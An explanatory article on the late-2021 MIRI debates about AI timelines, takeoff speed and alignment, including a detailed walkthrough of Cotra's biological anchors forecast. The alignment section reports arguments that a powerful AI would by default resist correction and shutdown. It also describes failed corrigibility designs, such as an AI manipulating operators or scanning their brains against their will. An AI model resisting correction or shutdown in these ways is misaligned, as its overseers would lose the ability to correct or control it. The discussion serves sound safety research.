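# The Late-2021 Debates Between MIRI and Open Philanthropy-Affiliated Researchers on AI Timelines, Takeoff and Alignment

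## Who took part and what each side already believed

The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations are a series of chat logs and essays about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Berkeley nonprofit that works on AGI's dangers, hosted the chats on Discord between September and November 2021. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, spoke in nearly all of them. He expected AGI to arrive abruptly and most probably kill everyone. Most of the people he argued with also took that danger seriously, but several expected AI to become more useful and more disruptive at a fairly smooth pace, with plenty of visible change along the way. Two of his opponents worked for Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that had tried to estimate when advanced AI would arrive based on the computing power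 it might need.

### Terms

*Timelines* are estimates of when AGI will arrive, usually given as probability distributions rather than single years. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects to overwhelming ones. "Slow" and "fast" describe the speed of that change, whatever year it starts.

Open Philanthropy's staff often preferred to forecast *transformative AI*, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Transformative AI does not require AGI, because many specialised systems might together remake the economy even if none of them could do everything a person can.

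*Compute* is computing power. Forecasters count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Training modern AI systems takes a lot of compute because they are neural networks, programs with a huge number of adjustable values called parameters, and training adjusts those values repeatedly until the outputs improve. In 2021 the most prominent example was GPT-3, a text-generating model that OpenAI had introduced the year before, with about a hundred times as many parameters as its predecessor.

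*Alignment* is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. *Prosaic alignment* is alignment work that assumes developers will reach AGI with methods much like today's machine learning. On that assumption, researchers can start work on the safety of such systems now, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence.

### The logs and their dates

Nate Soares of MIRI moderated the first conversations, between Yudkowsky and the researcher Richard Ngo. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, edited and posted the series, and he writes in *2021 MIRI Conversations* that Matthew Graves did much of the formatting. MIRI fixed typos and a few confusing sentences, moved some messages to make the exchange easier to follow, and withheld nothing of substance except the names of people who did not want to be cited. *AI views and disagreements AMA*, which announced the closing question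 session, describes the result as "almost entirely raw and unedited". A reader who took part in the question session of *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* put the total length at 198,846 words.

The participants were thinking aloud and sometimes talked past one another. In a note added in November, Yudkowsky conceded that his answers in the first conversation could look evasive, because he had come with points he wanted to make while Ngo had come with questions. He also asked readers not to summarise any argument as his "main" one, because he chose what to argue based on what the other person found hard to accept. The same caution applies to the logs generally, since an argument in them is often a reply to one person's doubt, and its prominence is a poor guide to how much weight the speaker put on it.

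In its index of the series, MIRI gives these dates for the main exchanges:

- 5–12 September: Ngo and Yudkowsky on how hard alignment is.
- 14 September: the same two on how AI systems gain capabilities.
- 14–15 September: Yudkowsky comments on "Takeoff Speeds", a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano, and then debates him live.
- 18–20 September: Soares, Jaan Tallinn and Yudkowsky on how an AGI would think.
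- 20–24 September: Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Yudkowsky on AI progress, in two logs, with a separate log of Carl Shulman and Yudkowsky (21–22 September) in between.
- 23 September – 2 October: a group discussion of technology forecasting.
- 25 September and 4 October: Ngo sets out his own view of alignment, then finishes his exchange with Yudkowsky.
- 19 October: Yudkowsky's essay "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works", which came out in December.
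- 19 October – 27 November: Christiano and Yudkowsky finish theirs, on near-term predictions and the evolution of human intelligence.
- 6–14 November: Rohin Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures.
- 23 December: Holden Karnofsky's written reply to the biology essay.

The dates given for the chats are when people typed the messages, which were published weeks or months later. MIRI (2021) posted the mid-September "Takeoff Speeds" log on 22 November. The last logs came out on 28 February 2022 (MIRI, *February 2022 Newsletter*, 2022), two days before the question session. The delay in publication matters when scoring predictions, because a forecast typed in September may appear on a page dated two months later. Some logs also include comments that the speakers added in November after rereading their messages.

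### The participants and Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It has been one of the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk since 2015. On 18 November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

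Cotra and Karnofsky were the only people named above who were on Open Philanthropy's staff in 2021. Cotra had written its 2020 report on "biological anchors", which uses the computing power of the brain to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. Karnofsky had co-founded the organisation and was by then its co-chief executive.

Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, though he is the participant readers most easily mistake for an Open Philanthropy employee. He had founded ARC after leading alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. At OpenAI he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the now standard technique of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. His outlook was close to Cotra's, and the two are married.

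The others worked elsewhere. The introduction to *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists Shulman at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, Shah at the AI company DeepMind, and Ngo at OpenAI. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had become a funder of AI safety work, did not represent Open Philanthropy either. Yudkowsky called the people whose doubts he was trying to address "OpenPhil-adjacent folks". The loose label fits, because they shared a social world and many assumptions but most did not work for Open Philanthropy. They were not speaking for their own employers either, and MIRI noted that everyone at the closing session answered in a personal capacity.

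Five years later, Cotra works on the risk of humans losing control of AI at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, according to her METR staff page, *Ajeya Cotra*. Karnofsky is at the AI company Anthropic, where he helps design its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile, *Holden Karnofsky*. Christiano still heads ARC and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 he also joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, along with its safety and security committee, and became a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) less precisely describes him as joining both boards. Yudkowsky and Soares have taken their case to the public. They published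 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and a year later Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, were giving away copies and calling for "all hands on deck".

### The debate of 2008

Yudkowsky had already debated a version of this question in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson, in front of thousands of blog readers. According to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades and no single day marks the change. He also expected the first AIs to be uploads, human brains copied into software. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had begun to build human-like AIs, extra compute and the AIs' own abilities would carry them far beyond human level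 in anywhere from a few hours to a few years. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading, which makes Hanson's particular scenario look unlikely, and Christiano became the leading defender of gradual change. In 2021, Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed about how well Yudkowsky's side of the debate had held up. Yudkowsky said that GPT-3 had a simpler design, and generalised across more subjects, than even he had thought likely when he argued with Hanson, and he counted this in his own favour. Ngo agreed that this counted against Hanson. But GPT-3 could also do a range of reasoning tasks without acting much like something with goals, and Ngo took that as some evidence against Yudkowsky's picture of intelligence.

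### Two starting positions

MIRI labels the two views "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff". In Yudkowsky's hard-takeoff view, nobody yet knows how to build AGI, and it is hard to say what path leads there or how long it is. When somebody finds out, it will probably come as a surprise, and the resulting system will very quickly gain abilities that could save or destroy the world. Yudkowsky did not think GPT-3 was most of the way to AGI. He described it to Ngo as a great mass of memorised shallow patterns, and suspected that making the same kind of network bigger would not, by itself, produce a true AGI.

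He also expected the arrival to be fatal, which is a separate belief about alignment. In a discussion from early September that MIRI lists as background to the series, he called the situation "incredibly grim", saying that the field had made almost no progress on alignment and that he had no ideas that seemed likely to change that. He thought success would require a development that he would not have predicted from his own model of the world, which he called, with deliberate exaggeration, a miracle.

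According to MIRI's summary, Christiano's soft takeoff view is that researchers already have essentially the right technology in systems like GPT-3 and now need to scale it up with more compute over the coming decades, which will increase its impact gradually and predictably. Christiano was less certain than this summary suggests. He told Alexander that he still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, so he and Yudkowsky disagreed about which outcome was more likely, and a single surprising year could not have refuted him outright.

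The critics also differed among themselves on alignment. Ngo agreed from the start that aligning arbitrarily capable AIs looked very difficult. He was more hopeful because he thought that, past a certain point, AIs would do most of the alignment work. He also said he had broad uncertainty about how difficult alignment would be.

The shape of takeoff mattered to all of them because it determines how much anyone can learn in advance. According to Astral Codex Ten, if change is gradual, researchers can test AIs that are slightly below human level, and governments will notice that something enormous is under way. But no single actor will control the outcome, which will emerge from competition among firms and states. If change is sudden, safety researchers must have their theory ready beforehand, without trial and error, and everything may depend on whoever builds the first system. A person's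 view of takeoff therefore strongly influences what they think is worth doing now.

The two sides reached these beliefs by different methods, which made the beliefs hard to compare. Yudkowsky reasoned from what he took to be deep regularities about intelligence, which he expected to hold in any realistic future. In the question session, Christiano said he held a broad distribution over possible worlds and answered most questions with probabilities. He suspected Yudkowsky of overselling his own way of thinking about the future, but attributed more of the trouble to communication style. Ngo thought the two sides had different attitudes to high-level abstractions and that more debate would probably run into the same obstacle.

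### When, and how fast

In 2021 Yudkowsky held shorter timelines than Christiano and expected a faster takeoff. Timelines concern when superhuman AI arrives and takeoff concerns how suddenly, so people can agree on one and disagree on the other. One forecaster might expect ten years of mounting upheaval that ends with superhuman AI in 2040, while another expects almost no change until a leap in a single week of 2040. They agree about the date but disagree about nearly everything a government could do before it. A third forecaster could expect the same one-week leap in 2090.

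The views still tend to go together because a gradualist expects large economic effects before AGI. AI had produced few of them by 2021, so a gradualist had reason to think AGI was still some way off. Yudkowsky's model doesn't require those effects to come first. If the missing piece is an insight, someone could find it next year or decades later, and the lack of economic effects is little evidence of which. So although he leaned toward short timelines, he declined to give a precise forecast.

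Estimates of timing can also change a lot. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that in November 2026 Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that, without a deliberate slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. This estimate concerns only timing, so whether the years leading up to superintelligence were smooth or sudden has to be checked separately against the record of those years.

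Open Philanthropy had studied these questions separately in its own research. Joe Carlsmith, who joined its "worldview investigations" team in 2019 and later led it, recalls an early summary of the hypotheses the team was examining: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) lists Cotra's biological anchors report under "AI soon".

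## The 2020 biological anchors report: from brain size to a date

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated when transformative AI (TAI) might be developed. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model and how fast that much computation was becoming affordable, then used both estimates to find the year when such training would become affordable. The draft grew out of discussions with Christiano and with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, though Cotra cautioned that the conclusions were her own. It runs to over 200 pages with its appendices, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* says is probably why few people have read it in full. Karnofsky summarized the report for lay readers in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, where he called it the forecast he found most informative on the subject.

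Cotra roughly defined a transformative model as one that would speed up economic growth about tenfold, from around 3% a year to around 30%. She then asked how much compute researchers would need to train such a model if they had to use the architectures and algorithms of 2020, with two to five years to work out the design. Nobody could measure this, because nobody had trained one. But brains can do the relevant work, and researchers can roughly quantify a brain's computation, the genome that encodes the brain and the evolution that produced it. Cotra used these quantities as anchors, or starting points, which she then adjusted by judgement.

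The numbers are so large that only their powers of ten matter much. For comparison, DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, had the most compute-intensive training run of 2019. That run took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million.

### From a brain to a training run

Cotra put most of the weight in her forecast on the idea that a transformative model would be a neural network of roughly the brain's size. The human brain has some 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each fires roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. Cotra took these figures from a report by Carlsmith, and her central estimate for the whole brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She raised this tenfold for the model, to 10¹⁶, because artificial architectures still seemed crude next to evolved ones. The model's figure is per *subjective second*, the amount of experience a person would get through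 in a second, however fast the computer runs.

Cotra next estimated the number of parameters. In ordinary neural networks, each parameter takes part in about 1 to 100 operations per input. She guessed that a model keeping pace with human speech and reactions would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second. She settled on about 30, which gives a model of 3×10¹⁴ parameters, a little under the number of synapses in the brain.

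Bigger models need more training data, and Cotra extrapolated how much more from existing systems. Her formula for the whole training run is:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation per subjective second, and P is the number of parameters. K and α describe how the number of data points grows with P. Since α is about 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many data points. H is the length of each data point in subjective seconds, which Cotra called the *effective horizon length*.

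If H is nine hours (about 32,000 seconds) and K is 1,700, a value Cotra uses in one of her examples, the model needs about 6.5×10¹⁴ data points. Running it at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for the length of every data point takes about 2×10³⁵ FLOP in total. Cotra's simulation drew each quantity from a wide range, and its median for horizons of this sort was 3×10³⁴ FLOP, within a factor of ten of this estimate.

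### The horizon problem

Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. It measures how much experience a model has to process, on average, before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. This takes about one word for a model that predicts the next word, but may take a year for a skill whose results only show after a year. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, which quotes her definition, describes her report as the earliest discussion of AI horizons that its authors know of.

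She thought that training with short horizons could probably automate more than 5% of all economically valuable labour. For example, a company could train a language model on internet text, tune it on transcripts of customer service calls, and then improve it using people's ratings of its answers, without waiting longer than the length of a phone call for feedback.

But she doubted that this would be enough for a single model to transform the economy. Such a model would probably have to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as a person does, and the systems of 2020 learned far less efficiently. GPT-3 had trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 3,000 years of human reading, and AlphaStar on 400,000 years of StarCraft. Cotra thought researchers were unlikely to write a learning algorithm as efficient as a human. More likely, training would have to find a model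 that was itself a fast learner, an approach called meta-learning. Natural selection had done something similar with animals, but it could compare brain designs only over generations, which lasted months or years. So her "naive" default was a horizon of months or years.

Meta-learning had achieved little by 2020, which could be a reason to doubt the whole picture. Cotra replied with a cost estimate. She priced a model that could learn a new video game as fast as a person, assuming a one-hour horizon, 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. That comes to about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million, so it was unsurprising that nobody had done it. (Her printed calculation has 10¹¹ where the parameter count belongs, but 3 billion is the figure that yields her answer.)

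There were also reasons to expect a horizon shorter than years. People can reward steps that look promising without waiting for the outcome, much as parents praise homework. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Some long-term behaviour may also be simple enough to learn from very few examples. OpenAI's Dota 2 bot had a horizon of about two minutes in a game that lasts about twenty, but it beat strong human players because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

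The effective horizon depends heavily on the mix of training data. In one of Cotra's toy models, some fraction of the data goes to the shortest tasks, the same fraction of what is left goes to tasks ten times longer, and so on up to tasks lasting 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that fraction is 80%, and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Cotra didn't think she could choose between these possibilities, so she split the brain-sized network into three anchors with different horizons.

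### The six anchors

This table gives the report's own medians and weights. Each weight is Cotra's probability that its anchor best describes the least compute that would have been enough with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | Brain-sized network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
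| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3×10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Brain-sized network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | Brain-sized network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

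Other accounts describe the anchors differently. In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander counts five anchors and puts the evolution anchor at 10⁴⁵ FLOP.

The lifetime anchor multiplies 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by the billion seconds it takes a person to reach peak productivity. The result is 10²⁴ FLOP, only ten times the compute used to train AlphaStar. Cotra raised the median a thousandfold, "somewhat arbitrarily", because existing models already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime and because babies are born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language.

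She then made a correction that affected the lifetime anchor most. If 10²³ FLOP were enough for a transformative model, some company would surely have trained one by 2020, or at least something with a huge economic effect. So she ruled out everything below AlphaStar's compute and partly discounted everything between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, discounting less as the figure rose. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and raised the lifetime median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. The correction is rough and relies on AI companies having been reasonably good at spotting what their money could buy.

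For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the brain-like 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second but cut the parameters to 750 million, one for each byte of information in human DNA, because evolution searched among compact genomes and not among all possible brains. She doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact. Her video-game example also gave evidence against the anchor. A mouse genome is about the same size as a human one, so if genome size were what mattered, a model that learned new games like a person should have cost under $3 million to train, yet nobody had one. She still gave the anchor 10%, mainly because the genome might indicate how much of an ordinary network's training has to involve long horizons.

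The evolution anchor requires an estimate of all the computation that animal nervous systems have ever done. Nervous systems go back about 600 million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra supposed that at any moment about 10²¹ creatures were alive, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's, doing 10,000 FLOP per second. That gives 10²⁵ FLOP every second and 10⁴¹ in total. Worms matter to the estimate because, by her figures, today's nematodes together do about as much computation as all living humans. She suspected that engineers could improve on evolution, since its populations were far larger than necessary and its signals of success were very noisy, but she did not lower the estimate to reflect this. Her calculation also omitted some computation, such as any that took place before true neurons evolved, and she treated the errors as offsetting each other.

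She set the weights starting with the anchor that required the most compute. AlphaStar used less compute than evolution used in one second, yet it could do far more than the first jellyfish-like animals, so she thought it about 90% likely that 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough. She could see a case for 75%, but not for 50% or lower. She then put 80% on the long-horizon network or an anchor requiring less compute, though she thought a reasonable person might say one in three. She said she divided that 80% among these anchors by intuition. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because the ways of shortening a horizon seemed likely to cut it by a factor of hundreds or thousands, but less likely to cut it by a million.

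### What a project could afford

The other half of the model uses three trends to estimate the largest training run that anyone would be willing and able to pay for.

Cotra assumed that spending on the most expensive training run would be $1 billion in 2025 and would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She based this ceiling on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. After that, spending could grow only as fast as GDP, at 3% a year.

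The report forecasts that a dollar would buy 4×10¹⁷ FLOP of compute in 2025, and that this amount would double every two and a half years up to a maximum of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Algorithmic progress would reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Cotra assumed that the requirement would halve every two years for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors, every three years for the short-horizon and genome anchors, and every three and a half years for the lifetime anchor. She also capped the total reduction by 2100 at about a hundredfold for the anchors that required the least compute and a hundred-thousandfold for the evolution anchor.

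These rates of algorithmic progress were slower than those in the studies Cotra cited. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which took six image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019 and retrained each until it matched the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 system. The compute required fell 44-fold over the period, halving about every 16 months. Christiano's reading of an older survey of six other fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra lengthened these times because the studies covered narrow tasks with clear benchmarks, which researchers could work on directly. They could not do that for a transformative model that did not yet exist. The argument is plausible, but she had little evidence for how large the adjustment should be, and she acknowledged "massive room for judgment". She also wrote that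 she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main component of the model. Later measurements found much faster progress than she had assumed.

### Working one anchor through to a year

The two halves combine into one condition. An anchor is affordable in the first year *t* for which:

R ÷ A(t) ≤ S(t) × D(t)

R is the compute required with 2020 methods, and A(t) is the factor by which better algorithms have reduced it since. S(t) is the most anyone will spend on a training run, in dollars, and D(t) is the FLOP a dollar buys.

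The medium-horizon network, the anchor with the most weight, has a median R of 3×10³⁴, which halves every two years until it has fallen a thousandfold. In 2025 the requirement is about 5×10³³ FLOP, roughly 13 million times the 4×10²⁶ that a billion dollars buys. By 2040 the requirement has reached its minimum of 3×10³¹. Spending has grown to about $180 billion and a dollar buys 2.6×10¹⁹ FLOP, so the largest affordable run is 4.6×10³⁰, about a sixth of what is needed. Spending reaches its ceiling two or three years later (taking US GDP as $21 trillion in 2020). Hardware keeps getting cheaper, and in 2044 some $430 billion buys 3.3×10³¹ FLOP, which is enough to meet the requirement.

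If this anchor is right, the chance that a transformative model is affordable passes 50% in about 2044. That assumes each trend runs at a constant rate until it hits its limit, and the date would be later if the trends levelled off gradually. The same calculation gives a median of about 2028 for the lifetime anchor, the mid-2030s for the short-horizon network, the early 2040s for the genome anchor and the early 2060s for the long-horizon network. The short- and long-horizon medians differ by a factor of ten million in compute but by less than thirty years, because exponential growth produces each tenfold increase in only a few years.

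To get a single forecast, Cotra did this for the whole probability distribution around each anchor, multiplied the results by the anchors' weights and added them up. She assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if none of the anchors was enough, so the total can't go above 90%.

### The result and how to read it

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that the model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The overall median is later than 2044 because the model puts a quarter of its weight on the long-horizon and evolution anchors and another tenth on "not this century".

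Cotra's best-guess settings gave 18% by 2036, and she adjusted this output to reach her final answer. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, recalled her bottom line from the exercise as roughly 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050. She added that this was close to her overall view at the time, since other ways of thinking about timelines had done little to move her. The adjustments are small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her conservative and aggressive settings gave 2% and 45% by 2036.

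Even that spread may have been too narrow. Cotra used a wide distribution for the compute required but a single value for each trend in price and algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later argued that this made the model overconfident.

Strictly speaking, the output is the probability that enough compute will be affordable by a given year. Compute could become affordable before anyone has the data or knowledge to use it, but someone could also find a cheaper method that no anchor describes. In December 2021, a separate dispute began over whether the resulting date is therefore a central estimate or a kind of upper bound.

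When Cotra released the draft in September 2020, in a post titled *Draft report on AI timelines*, she said that she had put most of her effort into the framework's structure and that the numbers were "very much in flux". The draft did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. She asked people not to share the key graphs on Facebook or Twitter without the reasoning behind them, and she published a spreadsheet that let anyone replace her assumptions with their own. One commenter on the post compared the framework to a climate model and argued that someone who thought data, not compute, was the bottleneck could use it by entering different numbers. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo recalls changing each parameter in the spreadsheet at the time to the value he thought more accurate and getting a median of about 2030.

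## September to November 2021: how hard it would be to align a powerful AI

Cotra's model estimates when a company could afford to train a transformative AI. The MIRI conversations began with a separate question, whether anyone could control such a system. On 5 September 2021 Yudkowsky opened the first chat by telling Ngo that he thought alignment was extremely difficult. They spent that session and another on 8 September trying to find where they disagreed.

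### Yudkowsky's argument

The conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky followed Ngo's questions, so the pieces of Yudkowsky's argument came up out of order. Put in sequence, they are:

1. Once one group can build AGI, others will soon be able to. Even if much else goes well, there will be only three months to two years in which just a few groups have it and can choose not to scale it up until it destroys the world.
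2. For humanity to survive, somebody has to use that time to stop everyone else from building a lethal system. Yudkowsky called such a step a *pivotal act*.
3. People can't do this unaided, or they could do it today. It takes an AI that is much better than humans at some hard kind of engineering.
4. An AI that good at engineering has to search very effectively through possible courses of action for ones that lead to a chosen result.
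5. By default, a search like that finds ways around obstacles, and people who try to correct the AI or shut it down are obstacles.
6. So the developers must remove the resistance without removing the ability. They have to do it before the time runs out, and a failed attempt with a powerful enough system kills everyone.

His usual example of a pivotal act was to have an AI build self-replicating nanomachines that melt all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He used the example to convey how powerful a pivotal act would have to be, and how far outside acceptable politics. He was not proposing to do it. He thought that getting the machines to work safely in the open air, with all its complications, would take far too much alignment, and he had an easier act in mind, which he didn't name.

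When Ngo and Yudkowsky talked again on 14 September, Yudkowsky proposed a test for whether an AI is "powerful" that doesn't involve politics. The AI must be able to work out how to make two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular level, but not the molecular level, and put them on a plate. He expected that the first AI able to do this would also be able to end the world.

Yudkowsky called the search in step 4 *consequentialism*. He meant considering possible actions, predicting what each would lead to, scoring the outcomes and picking actions that score well, not the ethical theory. A system can do this without consciously thinking about consequences. A cat tends to end up with a mouse wherever it starts the hunt, because evolution and its own past misses have tuned its brain that way, and Yudkowsky counted the whole cat as a baby consequentialist. He also asked people to imagine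 a mindless time machine that outputs whatever actions will in fact lead to more paperclips, including killing its builders if that would lead to more. He thought the danger came from the strength of the search, regardless of how the search works inside.

He also argued that it is hard to train an AI in only the harmless part of an ability. A system that learns to drive red cars well has learned nearly everything it needs to drive blue ones, whether or not anyone wanted that. Natural selection favored early humans who were good at chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the brains that resulted could also build nuclear power plants. An AI that could design nanomachines would, by default, probably also have skills for influencing people.

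### The laser analogy

Step 5 is the least obvious. Soares tried to clarify it with an analogy in notes he wrote on 12 September about the first two conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky. A laser that has to hit a small, distant target in changing conditions needs ways to refocus the beam in fog and redirect it when mirrors are in the way. A plan that reliably steers history towards one narrow outcome needs similar machinery, because otherwise the first surprise would knock it off course.

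Shutting the AI down is like scattering the beam, and changing its goal is like putting up a mirror. The developers want a plan that corrects for every disturbance except the ones they cause themselves. But for the purpose of hitting the target, those disturbances are no different from fog. Yudkowsky liked the analogy. He said it conveyed why he thought *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to accept correction, ran contrary to powerful planning and wasn't simply a separate feature to be added.

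The mathematics supports only part of this claim. A plan that trades five oranges for two apples, and then the two apples for four oranges, loses an orange for nothing. Theorems about such cases suggest that an agent that never defeats itself in this way will act as if it had consistent preferences. As Soares himself pointed out, the theorems don't specify what the agent would prefer. They therefore don't rule out an AI that prefers to let people correct it.

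The claim that such a preference is unnatural rests more on experience. MIRI had held workshops where people spent days trying to describe an AI that would let its operators shut it down without also steering them into doing so. In the November conversation between Shah and Yudkowsky, Soares said MIRI had hoped to show that the conflict was only superficial, and had failed. Some designs gave the AI a reason to talk people into shutting it down whenever things were going badly. Others made it willing to bet at absurd odds that nobody would press the button. He described one failure in which the AI would scan its operators' brains against their will and then have no need to listen to their protests. A small group's repeated failures are some evidence that a problem is hard, but much weaker evidence that it is too hard to solve in the time available, which is what Yudkowsky needed to show.

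Yudkowsky corrected Ngo's summaries when they left out the word "default". He said people could build a superintelligence that believed two plus two was five if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He objected when Ngo wrote that alignment methods "will not be good enough", but accepted the sentence once Ngo limited it to the current trajectory.

### Whether "consequentialism" predicts anything

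Ngo accepted that a large amount of consequentialism would be very dangerous. But he thought the AIs that mattered most would be the first ones above human level, and that these might depart from Yudkowsky's ideal consequentialist in many ways, as humans do. People's goals and styles of reasoning vary greatly with the culture they grow up in. Yudkowsky replied that people at the level of Einstein or von Neumann already show fewer such departures, and that a pivotal act would require an AI noticeably better than any human at nanoengineering.

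On 14 September Ngo made a broader objection. In 2008 Yudkowsky had put great weight on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself better at improving itself. AI had since become far more capable without it, so Ngo suspected that Yudkowsky was now trusting another powerful abstraction too much. Yudkowsky agreed that he had missed something but described the mistake differently. His argument had been about what happens once an AI is already very capable, and he still believed it. He said he had failed to foresee how far AI would get before then simply by using a lot more computing power.

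Ngo then asked Yudkowsky what the theory had successfully predicted. Yudkowsky gave mundane examples: people want some things more than others, think some outcomes more likely than others, and combine the two when they choose. If a regulation stops someone from making money one way, they will look for a way around it. He compared this with evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. Although everyone already knew that, he counted it as evidence for evolutionary psychology, because organisms could have evolved to enjoy rolling down hills instead. He thought there were only two examples of powerful general optimisation to study, natural selection and humans, and that people could either reason carefully about those or rely on some other theory without admitting it.

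Ngo found this unsatisfying because people tend to overrate a theory that elegantly fits facts they already have, and advance predictions are the best known protection against that. In a later comment, which Bensinger copied into the log of Shah and Yudkowsky's discussion, Ngo said he wanted a way to tell a crisp concept from an evocative metaphor. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was applying the wrong standard, because Newton's theory of gravity should predict how planets move, but people judge calculus by whether it applies to the case at hand.

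Yudkowsky's everyday examples don't settle whether his theory applies, because they also fit Ngo's picture of an AI that is brilliant at science but has only a weak drive to pursue goals in the world. Humans weigh outcomes, but that doesn't show how soon training will produce an AI that does so across every subject, or whether this will happen before AI can help with alignment. Yudkowsky accepted part of this, saying that if the matter were as certain as thermodynamics, he would just call Ngo's proposals perpetual motion machines and end the debate. Still, when Ngo pressed him for the chance that a "miracle" would save humanity, he put it below 10%, largely because he thought people were unprepared to take advantage of one.

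### Ngo's safer routes

Ngo's candidate for a pivotal act was to have AI make progress on alignment faster than people can. He expected AIs to be far better than humans at understanding the world before they were far better at seeking power. He argued that evolution selected human brains for surviving and competing for status but hardly optimised them for science, so it should be easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at science than one equally good at conquest. Yudkowsky broadly agreed but thought Ngo would overestimate the gap between the two abilities until he understood what they had in common.

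They agreed most about theorem proving. If a machine-checkable proof of one very hard theorem would somehow save the world, Yudkowsky said, he would drop everything else and work on that. A system that had memorised a vast number of shallow proof patterns might manage it without becoming dangerous. But he thought science was a harder case for three reasons:

- People have to understand and judge the results, whereas a computer can check a proof.
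- A scientist forms hypotheses about the real world, so an AI scientist has to model that world.
- Designing an experiment means searching for actions that have particular consequences.

He thought using an AI to do alignment research was even worse, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. In his view, anyone who could make that safe could perform an easier pivotal act first.

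Ngo asked how designing nanomachines differed from predicting how proteins fold, which DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had recently learned to do without becoming a general intelligence. Yudkowsky said his view might depend on the answer. If both tasks took the same kind of thinking, he said, someone might be able to build nanotechnology using a successor to AlphaFold 2 that was just as harmless. He doubted this but called a version of it one of the more plausible miracles he could name in advance.

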